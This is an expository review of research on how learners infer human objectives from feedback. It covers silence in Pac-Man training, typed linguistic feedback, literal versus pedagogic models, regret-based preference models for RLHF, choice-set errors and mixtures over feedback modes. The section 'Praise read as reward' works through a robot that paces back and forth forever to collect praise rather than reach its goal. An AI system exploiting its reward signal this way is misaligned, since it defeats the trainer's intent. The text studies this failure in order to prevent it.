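When a trainer's praise tapers off into silence, the learner has to interpret the silence. It can mean that all is well, that the action was poor, or that the trainer could not tell or was not looking. Cederborg and colleagues studied this with 26 volunteers from a university campus, who watched videos of Pac-Man, a character that eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding a ghost. After each move, the volunteers could press "c" for a correct action or "b" for a bad one. On average, they stayed silent 30% of the time.

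The learner already had the game's own score to learn from, and it used the presses to decide which moves to try. The method, called *policy shaping*, treats each press as a verdict on an action that is right with probability C, which the researchers set to 0.7. If Δ is the number of "c" presses minus the number of "b" presses for an action in a given state, the probability that the action is good is

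C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

The learner's estimate is 0.50 with no presses, 0.70 after one "c" (approval) and 0.84 after two, so silence does not change it. A learner that treats silence as approval would instead add a "c" wherever the person pressed nothing, and one that treats it as disapproval would add a "b".

Each volunteer first judged two videos with no guidance about silence. Cederborg and colleagues then told 13 of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had not made a mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone judged the same two videos again, flipped left to right so that they looked new. The researchers measured the quality of the feedback by the learner's average score over 1,000 games:

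| Source of feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no guidance about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Instructions clearly affected the feedback. Telling people that silence meant "good" removed most of the benefit of having a human teacher on board 3, while telling them that it meant "bad" made almost no difference. Tiredness is not a good explanation, because both groups were judging the videos for the second time. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may naturally use silence as approval, and that instructions about silence only confuse matters. But if so, telling people that silence meant "good" should have been harmless, because it matched their habit. That instruction also asked people to press "b" whenever Pac-Man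 could have done better, not just when he made a bad move, and this harsher standard may have reduced the benefit.

The differences are also less certain than they look. The reported margins of error for the human teachers, about one to six points, are calculated as if each teacher's 30 learning runs were separate samples, so they understate how much the results might change with a different group of 13 people.

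Cederborg and colleagues then varied how the learner interpreted silence. Treating it as "good" worked best, even for people who had been told that it would mean "bad". The researchers' explanation is that the moves in the videos came from the experimenters' own games and were much better than random. A learner that marked every move as good, with no human feedback, did significantly better than one that marked every move as bad. The result is therefore not clear evidence that people mean silence as approval regardless of what they are told. Treating silence as "bad" might have worked better if the videos had been full of mistakes. Cederborg and colleagues add that the best interpretation may differ between teachers, and that some people's silence may carry no information.

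The simulated teacher did worse than the people, which the researchers had not expected. It judged moves against a single strategy and often marked them as bad even when they were part of another winning strategy. People approved of several good strategies. A learner that does well with program-generated feedback may therefore face a different problem with people, though not always a harder one.

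### What people say when they can say anything

Buttons and sliders limit what people can express. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let teachers type whatever they liked instead. They split 208 crowd workers into pairs of one teacher and one learner. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. The teacher could see the values and sent chat messages after each attempt. Each pair played ten levels.

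Sumers and colleagues sorted the messages into three forms:

- Evaluative feedback judges what the learner did: "Not a good move".
- Imperative feedback names what the learner should have done: "Top left would have been better". It is an instruction that arrives after the event.
- Descriptive feedback is about the features that matter: "I think Yellow is bad".

Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptive in 34% and imperative in 6%. The figures total more than 100% because teachers sometimes used several forms in one episode. They are estimates from a classifier trained on 685 labelled messages from pilot experiments. Commands may be rare here because, in this game, it is easier to type that pink is good than to spell out which of 20 objects to collect, and in what combination. A person directing a robot around a kitchen might give many more.

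Teachers also changed the mix over time, starting mostly with descriptions and moving to evaluations as the learners improved. When learners did badly on the sixth level, teachers shifted back toward descriptions. A teacher's choice of mode thus depends partly on how well the learner is doing, which is one more reason not to treat each message as independent evidence.

Sumers and colleagues' artificial learners had to work out the form for themselves. In their model, each message has a sentiment, ζ, which is a number for how positive it is, and a list of target features, f, that it refers to. The learner assumes that

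ζ = f · w + noise,

where w is the list of weights the teacher puts on the features, and updates its beliefs about w after each message. The form decides what goes into f. Suppose the learner has just collected three pink circles and a yellow square. If the teacher types "great", the credit goes to all four objects. "Pink circles are great" is just as positive, but it leaves the yellow square out.

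The researchers built three learners. The "literal" learner used the model unchanged. The "pragmatic" learner added two rules, based on the idea that speakers are brief and mention what is relevant. If a teacher named something without any sentiment, as in "top left", this learner assumed approval. It also lowered its estimate of every feature the teacher had not mentioned. The third learner was a small neural network trained on the conversations between human pairs to predict the weights directly.

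Another 148 people then each taught one of the three learners. The pragmatic learner earned 42.8% of the highest possible score on average, against 34.7% for the literal one and 35.0% for the neural network. Human learners had earned 44.3%, though they could see their scores. The difference between the pragmatic and literal learners was statistically significant, but the difference between the neural network and the literal learner was not.

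The extra rules helped most with descriptions. Using only the descriptive messages from the original conversations, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2% on 100 new levels and the literal one scored 40.6%. Teachers were leaving things out and relying on the learner to fill them in, so their omissions were also evidence, as silence was for Pac-Man. But the second rule suits a game in which most features are worth little and a teacher can name the good ones in a few words. When someone tells a household robot to be careful with the mug, for example, they don't mean that the table doesn't matter.

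## What happens when the learner assumes the wrong mode?

### Praise read as reward

A trainer gives a robot +1 for each step towards a goal and −0.5 for each step away. She means each number as a verdict on one step, but the robot takes the numbers for reward and tries to collect as much as it can. It starts two steps from the goal, where the task ends. Its discount factor is 0.9, so a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay. Walking to the goal earns it

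1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

If it steps forward and back instead, the first two steps earn 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Each later pair is worth 0.81 times as much as the pair before, so pacing for ever earns

0.55 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.9.

The robot never reaches the goal. The trainer would have to penalise each step back by more than 0.71 to make the goal worth more than the loop, and Ho and colleagues' virtual-dog experiments suggest that people don't choose penalties with this in mind.

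The mistake does more harm when the robot plans further ahead. With a discount factor below about 0.82, the robot walks to the goal. With a factor of zero, it takes whichever step earns the most praise, which is what the trainer wanted. Her feedback ranks the steps correctly, so the robot can go wrong only if it adds up the feedback across steps.

### Literal people and teachers

A robot can also misjudge what a demonstration is for. It may take a literal person for a teacher, or a teacher for a literal person, and Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is safer. They define four players:

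- The literal human, H0, acts to achieve the objective herself.
- The literal robot, R0, does the best it can on the assumption that it faces H0.
- The pedagogic human, H1, adapts to the literal robot, so that the two of them do at least as well as H0 and R0 did.
- The pedagogic robot, R1, does the best it can on the assumption that it faces H1.

The human and the robot share a payoff, U. It can be the reward the robot goes on to collect, or the accuracy of its guess about the objective. Milli and Dragan prove that

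U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

Each inequality takes one step:

1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best response to H1, so no other robot does better with her.
2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 by definition does at least as well with R0 as H0 does.
3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best response to H0.

It follows that a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof assumes that the robot responds perfectly at each level, but the human can be irrational to any degree, provided her teaching doesn't make things worse.

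Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and others. Sixty crowd workers moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. In one condition, people earned a bonus only for the points they scored themselves. In the other, the teaching condition, they knew that a learner would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that the learner's points would also count towards their bonus. People in the teaching condition were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

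Each robot then guessed which of the eight reward functions a person had. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with teachers, which contradicts the first inequality. This difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the literal robot is better with teachers. Still, the pedagogic robot got no visible benefit from its more elaborate model, even with the people the model was meant for.

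One explanation is that many of the teachers weren't teaching in the way the model assumes. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of people in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, but it still beat the literal robot, whose accuracy hardly changed. Real teachers must therefore depart from the model in other ways that hurt the pedagogic robot more, and Milli and Dragan do not know what these are.

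### How much does the theorem settle?

The theorem ranks the payoffs but doesn't give the size of the differences between them. In the example of the walker who may or may not be allowed on the grass, both robots guess "allowed" after seeing her on the grass and "forbidden" after seeing her on the pavement. If the payoff is the accuracy of this guess, neither robot loses anything by assuming the wrong mode. The pedagogic robot's overconfidence causes trouble only if a literal walker who first took the pavement later steps onto the grass, leaving the robot with no candidate objective that fits.

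In other cases the safer-looking mistake is the expensive one. These payoffs satisfy the ranking:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Literal human | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Taking a teacher for a literal person costs 0.25, while taking a literal person for a teacher costs only 0.05. If p is the probability that the person is a teacher, the pedagogic robot does better on average when

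0.25 × p > 0.05 × (1 − p),

which means whenever p is more than one in six. The middle of the ranking is a poor guide here because it compares two pairs that differ in both the human and the robot, and a designer can usually choose only the robot.

The theorem supports choosing the literal robot if the designer cares about the worst case. The literal robot's lowest payoff in the table is 0.65 and the pedagogic robot's is 0.60, and the ranking guarantees that the literal robot's lowest payoff is never below the pedagogic robot's. A designer who cares about the average also needs to know how common teachers are and how much each mistake lowers the payoff. The experiment with the coloured tiles is more helpful here than the theorem, because the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic robot in both conditions, but it is only one experiment with one model of teaching.

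### Why better prediction can mean worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it a more accurate model of teachers, in which a person picks each action from the pedagogic policy with probability α and from the literal policy otherwise. With α at 0.5, the mixture predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses about the objective did not improve.

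Milli and Dragan then proved that a model which predicts people better can even make a robot's inferences worse. Their example has two objectives, three actions and nine observations:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times observed under objective 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times observed under objective 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability under objective 1, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Probability under objective 2, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
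| Probability under objective 2, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 predicts the actions better. It gives the nine observations a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, which is four times model 2's probability of (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵.

Now let the robot work backwards from each action to the objective, starting from an even prior. Both models identify the objective with certainty from x or z, so only the three observations of y matter. Model 1 gives each objective a probability of 1/2 after y, so it assigns the three correct answers a joint probability of 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 gives objective 1 a probability of 1/3 and objective 2 a probability of 2/3. Its joint probability for the correct answers is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148, so it infers objectives better. (The paper prints this product with one factor of 2/3 too many, which would reverse the result.)

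The proof is correct, but the example is a little artificial. Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. It scores lower because the even prior is wrong for these data, in which objective 2 occurs twice as often as objective 1. Model 2's mistake happens to compensate for the wrong prior. With a prior of 1/3 on objective 1 and 2/3 on objective 2, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 would score 0.128.

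Even without a bad prior, one imperfect model can predict people better than another and still infer their objectives less well. Suppose one model is very good at predicting how fast people walk, and speed has nothing to do with the objective. The speed is then equally probable under every candidate objective, so it cancels out of the posterior, and predicting it well doesn't improve the inference. If the model is also slightly worse than the other at predicting the choice of route, which does depend on the objective, it will predict people better overall but infer what they want less well. Designers should therefore compare models by their inferences on tasks where the objective is known. Milli and Dragan note that training a model directly for inference is harder, because each step requires a sum over all the candidate objectives.

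### Comparisons: summed reward or regret?

A learner can misread comparisons too. The person sees both clips and the learner knows which one she picked, but it still has to assume what she based her choice on. It usually assumes that she prefers the clip in which the system collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how well the system acted.

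A person might be asked to choose between two short clips of a delivery van that receives a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. In the first clip the van drives two steps away from its destination, and in the second it drives two steps towards it. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either one. Most people would presumably choose the second.

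Knox and colleagues capture this with *regret*, the amount of reward the system gives up by not acting optimally. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is

regret = V\*(start) − [summed reward + V\*(end)],

where V\*(s) is the total that an optimal policy would collect from state s onward. The van that drives away has a regret of 4, because it wastes two steps and then has to make them up, and the other van has a regret of 0. The two models of the person are

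- summed reward: P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(sum₂ − sum₁))
- regret: P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂)).

The first model is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. If outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, the V\* terms drop out and the two models agree. The choice matters when clips show only part of a task, as they usually do when a learner asks people for comparisons.

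To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught crowd workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with 50 points for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. They then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They scored each model by its average *log loss*, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the answers people gave. Regret scored 0.57, summed reward 0.62 and coin-tossing 0.69. Regret therefore fits better, but both models leave most of the uncertainty in place. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving a typical answer a probability of about 57%, against 54% for summed reward. (Answers of "same" hold these figures down, since no model can score better than a coin toss on them.)

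A second test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the exact formulas. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, which summed reward alone can't explain. However, the participants were trained in the game, and the researchers removed people who seemed not to understand it. This matters because people can't judge regret if they can't tell a good move from a bad one.

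### What a learner gets from misreading regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what happens if people compare regret and the learner assumes summed reward. The regret of a clip is the sum, with its sign flipped, of each action's *optimal advantage*:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

The optimal advantage resembles the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues used to describe praise, but it compares an action with the best possible behaviour instead of the learner's usual behaviour, so it is never above zero. When the learner looks for numbers whose sums explain the comparisons, it finds optimal advantages and uses them as rewards.

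For example, a robot might start two steps from the goal in a corridor where each step has a reward of −1. A step forward has an optimal advantage of 0. A step back has an optimal advantage of −2, because the robot wastes that step and needs another to undo it. The learner has therefore replaced a reward of −1 for every step with 0 for a step forward and −2 for a step back.

Mistaking advantages for rewards does not change which policies are optimal, whatever the discount factor. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of zero and all others have a negative advantage. No policy can therefore collect more than zero in total, and a policy collects zero only if it takes a best action every time. The mistake even makes learning faster, because the robot finds out at once whether a step was right.

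The result depends on the learner getting the zero right, but comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine where zero is. If we add 1 to the reward for every step, both clips gain the same amount and every predicted preference stays the same. If β is unknown, the scale is also undetermined. If we multiply the corridor's rewards of 0 and −2 by 0.75 and add 1, we get +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, the same numbers as in the praise example. A robot that adds them up will again pace back and forth.

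Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids. They compared treating the learned function as reward with taking the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, which approach performed better depended on whether the best loop earned a positive or a negative total, as they had predicted. A robot that treats the learned function as reward never finishes if some loop has a positive total. If every loop has a negative total, it always finishes, even in tasks where it should continue for ever.

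One partial remedy is to include clips that run past the end of the task and fix the reward after the end at zero. The human data from the delivery game were scored on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is the best possible score. Without such clips, the summed-reward learner scored −12.7, while the regret learner scored 0.999 on the same answers. With the clips and enough comparisons, both learners came close to the best score, although the regret learner did so more often when samples were small.

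Under the summed-reward model, a constant shift in the rewards is undetectable even when people really do compare summed rewards, so the −12.7 is not a clean measure of the harm from misreading people.

Knox and colleagues ran a cleaner test in simulation, generating comparisons with one model and learning from them with the other. Each model did best on comparisons it had generated. Assuming summed reward when the comparisons were based on regret did less damage than assuming regret when they were based on summed reward. As with teachers, the assumption that describes people better is not necessarily the safer one. Knox and colleagues do not find this worrying, because people don't seem to compare summed reward. That is reasonable for people on average, but their data don't rule out individuals who do.

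### Why the mistake can matter in a new environment

If the learner mistakes the optimal advantage for the reward, its policy may be optimal in the original environment but not in a new one. Suppose the goal moves to the other end of the corridor. A robot with the true reward function, −1 for every step until the task ends, turns round and walks to the new goal. A robot that uses the old optimal advantage as its reward still gets 0 for each step towards the old goal and −2 for each step towards the new one, so it goes the wrong way. The optimal advantage depends on the old corridor's layout because V\* depends on where the goal was. The learner therefore loses the main benefit of learning a reward function instead of copying behaviour, which is that a reward function can transfer to new environments.

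Knox and colleagues tested transfer in the delivery game. They took the reward functions they had learned from people's comparisons and tried them on 100 new maps with the same underlying rewards. The regret learner did better than the summed-reward learner with some amounts of data and about the same with others. In the two conditions with the largest gaps, the summed-reward learner failed to get close to the best score about twice as often. But this is a mild test of the problem. A function that works on new maps at all has to score things like sheep and road surfaces instead of particular squares, so it can store little of the old map's layout.

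The usual training method for language models avoids much of this trouble, perhaps by luck. Developers typically treat each reply as a single choice and don't add up scores over a conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that this is an odd way to use a reward function but the right way to use an optimal advantage function. The method therefore makes sense if preferences reflect regret, but the difference between reward and advantage would start to matter if developers used the learned scores to plan over many turns.

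*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes another approach, which is to change how people answer instead of changing the preference model. It gives a practical reason to keep the summed-reward model: learning a reward function with it is simpler. To compute regret, a learner has to re-estimate the value of optimal behaviour each time it revises its reward function.

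### When the learner imagines the wrong options

Many confusions between modes, such as taking a comparison for a demonstration, are mistakes about the choice set. Freedman and colleagues sorted such mistakes into five classes and measured how much damage each class does. They simulated a person who demonstrates routes through grids with patches of lava, always picking the best route in her choice set. The robot learns from the demonstration but assumes she chose from a different set.

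The table shows the average loss over 24 cases per class. The loss is how much less true reward the robot gets than one that knows the person's real choice set, so a negative number means the mistake helped.

| Could the person choose the best route? | The robot's set, compared with the person's | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
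| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

The first two rows are mirror images because the person demonstrates the best route either way if it is in both sets. Swapping the two sets therefore turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one, and if both versions are equally likely, the average loss is zero. That average is taken over randomly drawn sets, so it is little help to a designer whose robot makes the same harmful mistake every time.

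The average in the last row comes mostly from a few disasters like those described earlier, in which the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. The largest loss was 24.7. If the robot's set includes everything the person could have chosen, at least one option is usually worse than her choice, which keeps the robot from being wrong about every comparison. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards large choice sets. They add that a robot can sometimes detect that its model is wrong, because the person does something outside its set, and can then fall back on a safe policy.

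But a large set can also do harm, as Freedman and colleagues show with a more realistic bias. Their simulated person hears the word "goal" and considers only routes that end at the goal, so she demonstrates a long route through lava, although another route would avoid the lava by stopping elsewhere. The robot assumes that she considered the lava-free route and rejected it, and loses 0.666 as a result.

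A learner that mistakes a comparison for a demonstration can become confident in the wrong objective, as the three trajectories from the earlier worked example show. Trajectories A, B and C had rewards of 2, 1 and 0 under objective 1, and 1, 0 and 2 under objective 2. Suppose the person has objective 2, and the learner shows her A and B and asks which she prefers. If the learner treats her answer as a demonstration, it assumes she could have chosen C, the best trajectory under objective 2, so it counts either answer as evidence against that objective. A and B are each worth one point more under objective 1, so either choice multiplies the odds of objective 1 by 2.7. After ten questions, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of objective 1, whatever she answers.

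The opposite mistake is less harmful in this example. If a person with objective 1 demonstrates A and the learner records only that she prefers A to B, the odds stay even. The learner can make up for the lost evidence with more feedback, whereas more feedback makes the first mistake worse.

### Which errors stay small?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result. They measure the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical.

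The discouraging result applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering. For any model of the person and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every state, but whose objective the learner gets badly wrong. The given demonstrations are also the ones this person is most likely to produce. The squared distance between her true objective weights and the inferred ones is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of weights.

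Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing her behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. She might strongly favour a steering angle of exactly 14.203 degrees, but not 14.202 or 14.204. A preference this narrow accounts for almost no probability, so it barely affects the KL divergence, but it dominates the inference if the learner happened to record 14.203. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely in practice, which seems right.

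The encouraging result rules out these spikes by assuming that the person's behaviour is *strongly log-concave* in the weights. Roughly, this means that as the weight on something rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead them to choose vanilla. Under this assumption,

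average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the divergence is an average over the states the person visits, and c measures how sharply her behaviour depends on the weights. Better models of people then come with a guarantee of better inferences. The guarantee is weaker than it may look. It limits the squared error, so a designer who wants to halve the guaranteed error has to cut the divergence to a quarter. And if people with quite different objectives behave in much the same way, c is close to zero and the bound allows almost any error. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task in which the assumption fails.

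In their experiments, small errors in the learner's model of a person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip on a grid, and people who cared too much about the near future. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play got the players' landing target wrong, but its estimate improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into its model.

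This is good news for designers who have the right kind of model and need to refine it, but the tests were fairly easy. In each, the learner had only one unknown number to find, such as the position of the landing pad, and in the Lunar Lander test with real players its model moved straight towards their behaviour. Hong and colleagues also measure error in the weights, not in the robot's later behaviour. They point out that in some new environments even a small disagreement about rewards will lead to a large loss, so no general bound on performance is possible.

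Mistaking one mode for another is rarely a small error in this sense. In the example with A, B and C, the demonstration model gives two-thirds of its probability to C, which a person comparing A with B can't choose. *Human irrationality* (2021) examines another large error. It compares learners that know which type of irrationality a simulated person has with learners that always assume the Boltzmann model. Assuming the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a poor reward at the bottom of a grid because the better one at the top is too far ahead for her to consider. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model infers that she values the two rewards about equally.

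## How can a learner treat the mode as a second unknown?

A learner that is unsure of the mode can assign probabilities to the possible modes, as it already does for candidate objectives, instead of picking one.

### Summing over the modes

The probability of a piece of feedback c under a reward function r becomes

P(c | r) = Σ P(c | r, m) · P(m | r),

where the sum runs over every mode m on the learner's list. Statisticians call this a *mixture*. P(c | r, m) is the ordinary likelihood for one mode, with that mode's choice set, grounding and β. P(m | r) is the probability that someone with this objective would use that mode in the first place. Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior over objectives and modes,

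P(r, m | c) ∝ P(c | r, m) · P(m | r) · P(r),

and adding this up over the modes leaves the posterior for the objective alone.

Suppose someone pushes the mug-carrying arm downwards, and the push is equally likely to be a correction or an accident. Someone who wants the mug low makes 80% of her corrections downwards, and someone who wants it high makes 10% of them downwards. Accidental pushes mostly go sideways, and 20% of them go downwards whatever the person wants. With an even prior over the two objectives, the joint posterior is:

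| | Wants the mug low | Wants the mug high |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Accident | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The learner now gives "low" a probability of 0.77. If it had been certain that the push was a correction, it would have given 0.89. Its probability for the correction mode has also risen, from 0.50 to 0.69, because corrections go downwards more often than accidents do.

The joint posterior also lets the learner reinterpret old feedback. If the learner later finds out that the person wants the mug high, the probability that this push was an accident rises from 0.31 to 0.67. A learner that had already classified the push as a correction could not make this revision.

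The sum also limits the damage one misread item can do. Suppose that, under the learner's model of corrections, someone who wants the mug low always pushes down and someone who wants it high never does. If the learner is certain that a downward push was a correction, it rules out "high" permanently. If it uses the mixture instead, "high" keeps a probability of 0.14, because the push may have been an accident. The mixture also gives an intermediate result in the earlier example with trajectories A, B and C, where objective 1 gets 0.50 if the choice of A was a comparison, 0.73 if it was a demonstration, and about 0.59 if the two readings are equally likely.

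### When the choice of mode is evidence

In the mug example, the person was equally likely to correct the arm whatever she wanted, which is often unrealistic. If the arm is already carrying the mug high, someone who wants it high has nothing to correct. P(m | r) then differs between objectives, so the choice of mode is itself evidence about the objective, even if the person declares the mode.

Jeon and colleagues call the choice of mode a *meta-choice*, and they model it with the same Boltzmann formula they use for everything else. The person first picks a mode and then picks a piece of feedback within it. The probability of the mode is

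P(m | r) = exp(β₀ · V(m, r)) / Σ exp(β₀ · V(m′, r)),

where V(m, r) is the average reward of the trajectories she would end up with if she used mode m. The new parameter, β₀, sets how reliably she picks the most useful mode. Each mode keeps its own β for how well she carries it out, since someone may know that a correction would be best and still struggle to push a heavy arm.

An example shows what a stop reveals when the person could have made a correction instead. A robot is about to cross three tiles of lava on its way to a goal worth 4 points. The person can switch it off or push it onto a route that crosses only one lava tile. She minds lava either a little or a lot, with equal prior probability.

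| Outcome | Lava costs 2 per tile | Lava costs 6 per tile |
|---|---|---|
| Robot carries on | −2 | −14 |
| Person corrects the robot | 2 | −2 |
| Person switches it off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose she switches the robot off and every β is 1. A learner that considers only the off switch compares standing still with carrying on. Standing still is better under both objectives, so the stop hardly distinguishes between them, and the probability that she minds lava a lot rises only to 0.53. If the learner also considers the correction she didn't make, the probability rises to 0.91, because someone who minded lava only a little would probably have pushed the robot onto the corrected route, which is worth 2 points to such a person.

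Jeon and colleagues tested this idea with simulated people on a grid. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the better choice, and seeing the person do so made the learner more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, correcting was better, and the learner could infer that reaching the goal mattered because the person chose not to switch the robot off. In both layouts, a learner that took account of the meta-choice lost less reward in new environments than one that ignored it. The advantage grew with β₀ and disappeared when β₀ was zero, which means the simulated person picked a mode at random.

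The learner in those tests knew the person's β₀, which a real learner would not. Jeon and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the learner assumed values of β₀ from 0 to 10 while the simulated person's actual value stayed fixed. If she chose modes with at least moderate care (a β₀ of 2.5 or more), a wrong guess barely changed the posterior. If she chose at random, a learner that assumed deliberate choice ended up with a badly distorted posterior and lost a lot of reward. In the lava example, the right answer for such a person is 0.53, but the learner would believe 0.91. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to drop the assumption of deliberate choice for people who turn out to be poor at choosing modes.

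The test covers only people who choose carelessly. Others may choose a mode consistently but for reasons unrelated to the objective. If the off button is within reach and the arm isn't, a person may always press the button, and the learner will infer each time that she hates lava. Jeon and colleagues note that the model could include the person's effort, though they did not test this. A stop also looks nothing like a correction, so the mode was always known in these experiments. The experiments support using P(m | r) as evidence, but they provide little information about whether a learner can tell modes apart.

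A designer can also estimate this kind of evidence from data, without assuming that people choose well. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a network to predict when people will step in to correct a robot. It uses seven features of the robot's motion, such as how directly the robot is heading for a given goal. If the person steps in when a correction would be likely for one goal and unlikely for another, the robot shifts its belief towards the first. Timing improved the robot's early guesses, which otherwise relied on where the person grabbed the gripper and which way she began to move it. It gave limited gains once the correction was over, perhaps because where she let go already revealed most of what timing could add. The same researchers had found earlier that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems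 more competent, so the decision to correct depends on what people think of the robot as well as on what they want.

Whether a person chooses to speak can also be evidence of their goal. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) models a human and a robot who fetch a coloured gem from a maze with locked doors. For each gem, the program works out the best plan and lists the steps that need the robot's help, such as handing over a key. It assumes that the human will probably speak if the plan includes any such steps and will probably stay silent otherwise. Silence is therefore evidence that the human wants a gem they can reach alone. The language model GPT-3 supplies the probability of the exact words.

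The program's guesses about the goal correlated at 0.96 with those of human observers. But the researchers wrote an instruction for each of their 20 scenarios, so the experiment did not test how well the program interprets silence.

### Inferring how far ahead a speaker is thinking

The scope of a message can be unclear even when its form is obvious. "Take the spotted green one" might reflect a general liking for spots or just be the best advice for the mushrooms in view. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) built a listener that estimates the scope and the objective together.

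In their game, a guide advises tourists who are picking mushrooms. Green is worth 2 points, blue −2, spots 1 and stripes −1, while red and solid mushrooms get nothing for those features. The guide knows these values and sends one message before the tourist chooses from a patch of three mushrooms. An instruction names one of the nine possible mushrooms, and a description gives the value of one feature. The tourist may go on to other patches that the guide can't see. The guide's *horizon*, H, is the total number of patches the guide has in mind, and she tends to pick messages with a high value of

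U = (1/H) · reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) · average reward in future patches.

Instructions suit a short horizon. If the tourist can see the spotted green mushroom, following "take the spotted green one" is certain to earn them 3 points. But only a third of all possible patches contain that mushroom, and an obedient tourist picks at random in the others, so they earn an average of 0.75 points in future patches with the same instruction. With "green is worth 2", they earn an average of nearly 1.3, because three patches in four contain something green.

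The listener turns this around. It considers every combination of feature weights w and horizon H, and asks how probable the message u would be in the current patch s:

P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ P(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w),

with the sum running over the possible horizons. This is the mixture formula with the horizon in place of the mode. When the listener hears an instruction, it infers that the guide is probably thinking about this patch, and it draws cautious conclusions about the rest. When it hears that spots are valuable, it infers a longer horizon and becomes surer that spots are worth having elsewhere. It also infers that the features the guide didn't mention probably matter less. Both messages can lead it to the same mushroom now, but they lead to different choices later.

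Sumers and colleagues collected 2,772 messages from 99 people, who advised tourists visiting one, two or four patches. As the model predicts, people mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting two or four. The researchers passed the messages to several artificial listeners. The table shows the average reward each listener would earn in future patches, and how much reward it would lose over 25 choices if it also learned from its own experience.

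| Listener | Average future reward | Reward lost over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hears no message | – | 12.14 |
| Takes the message literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

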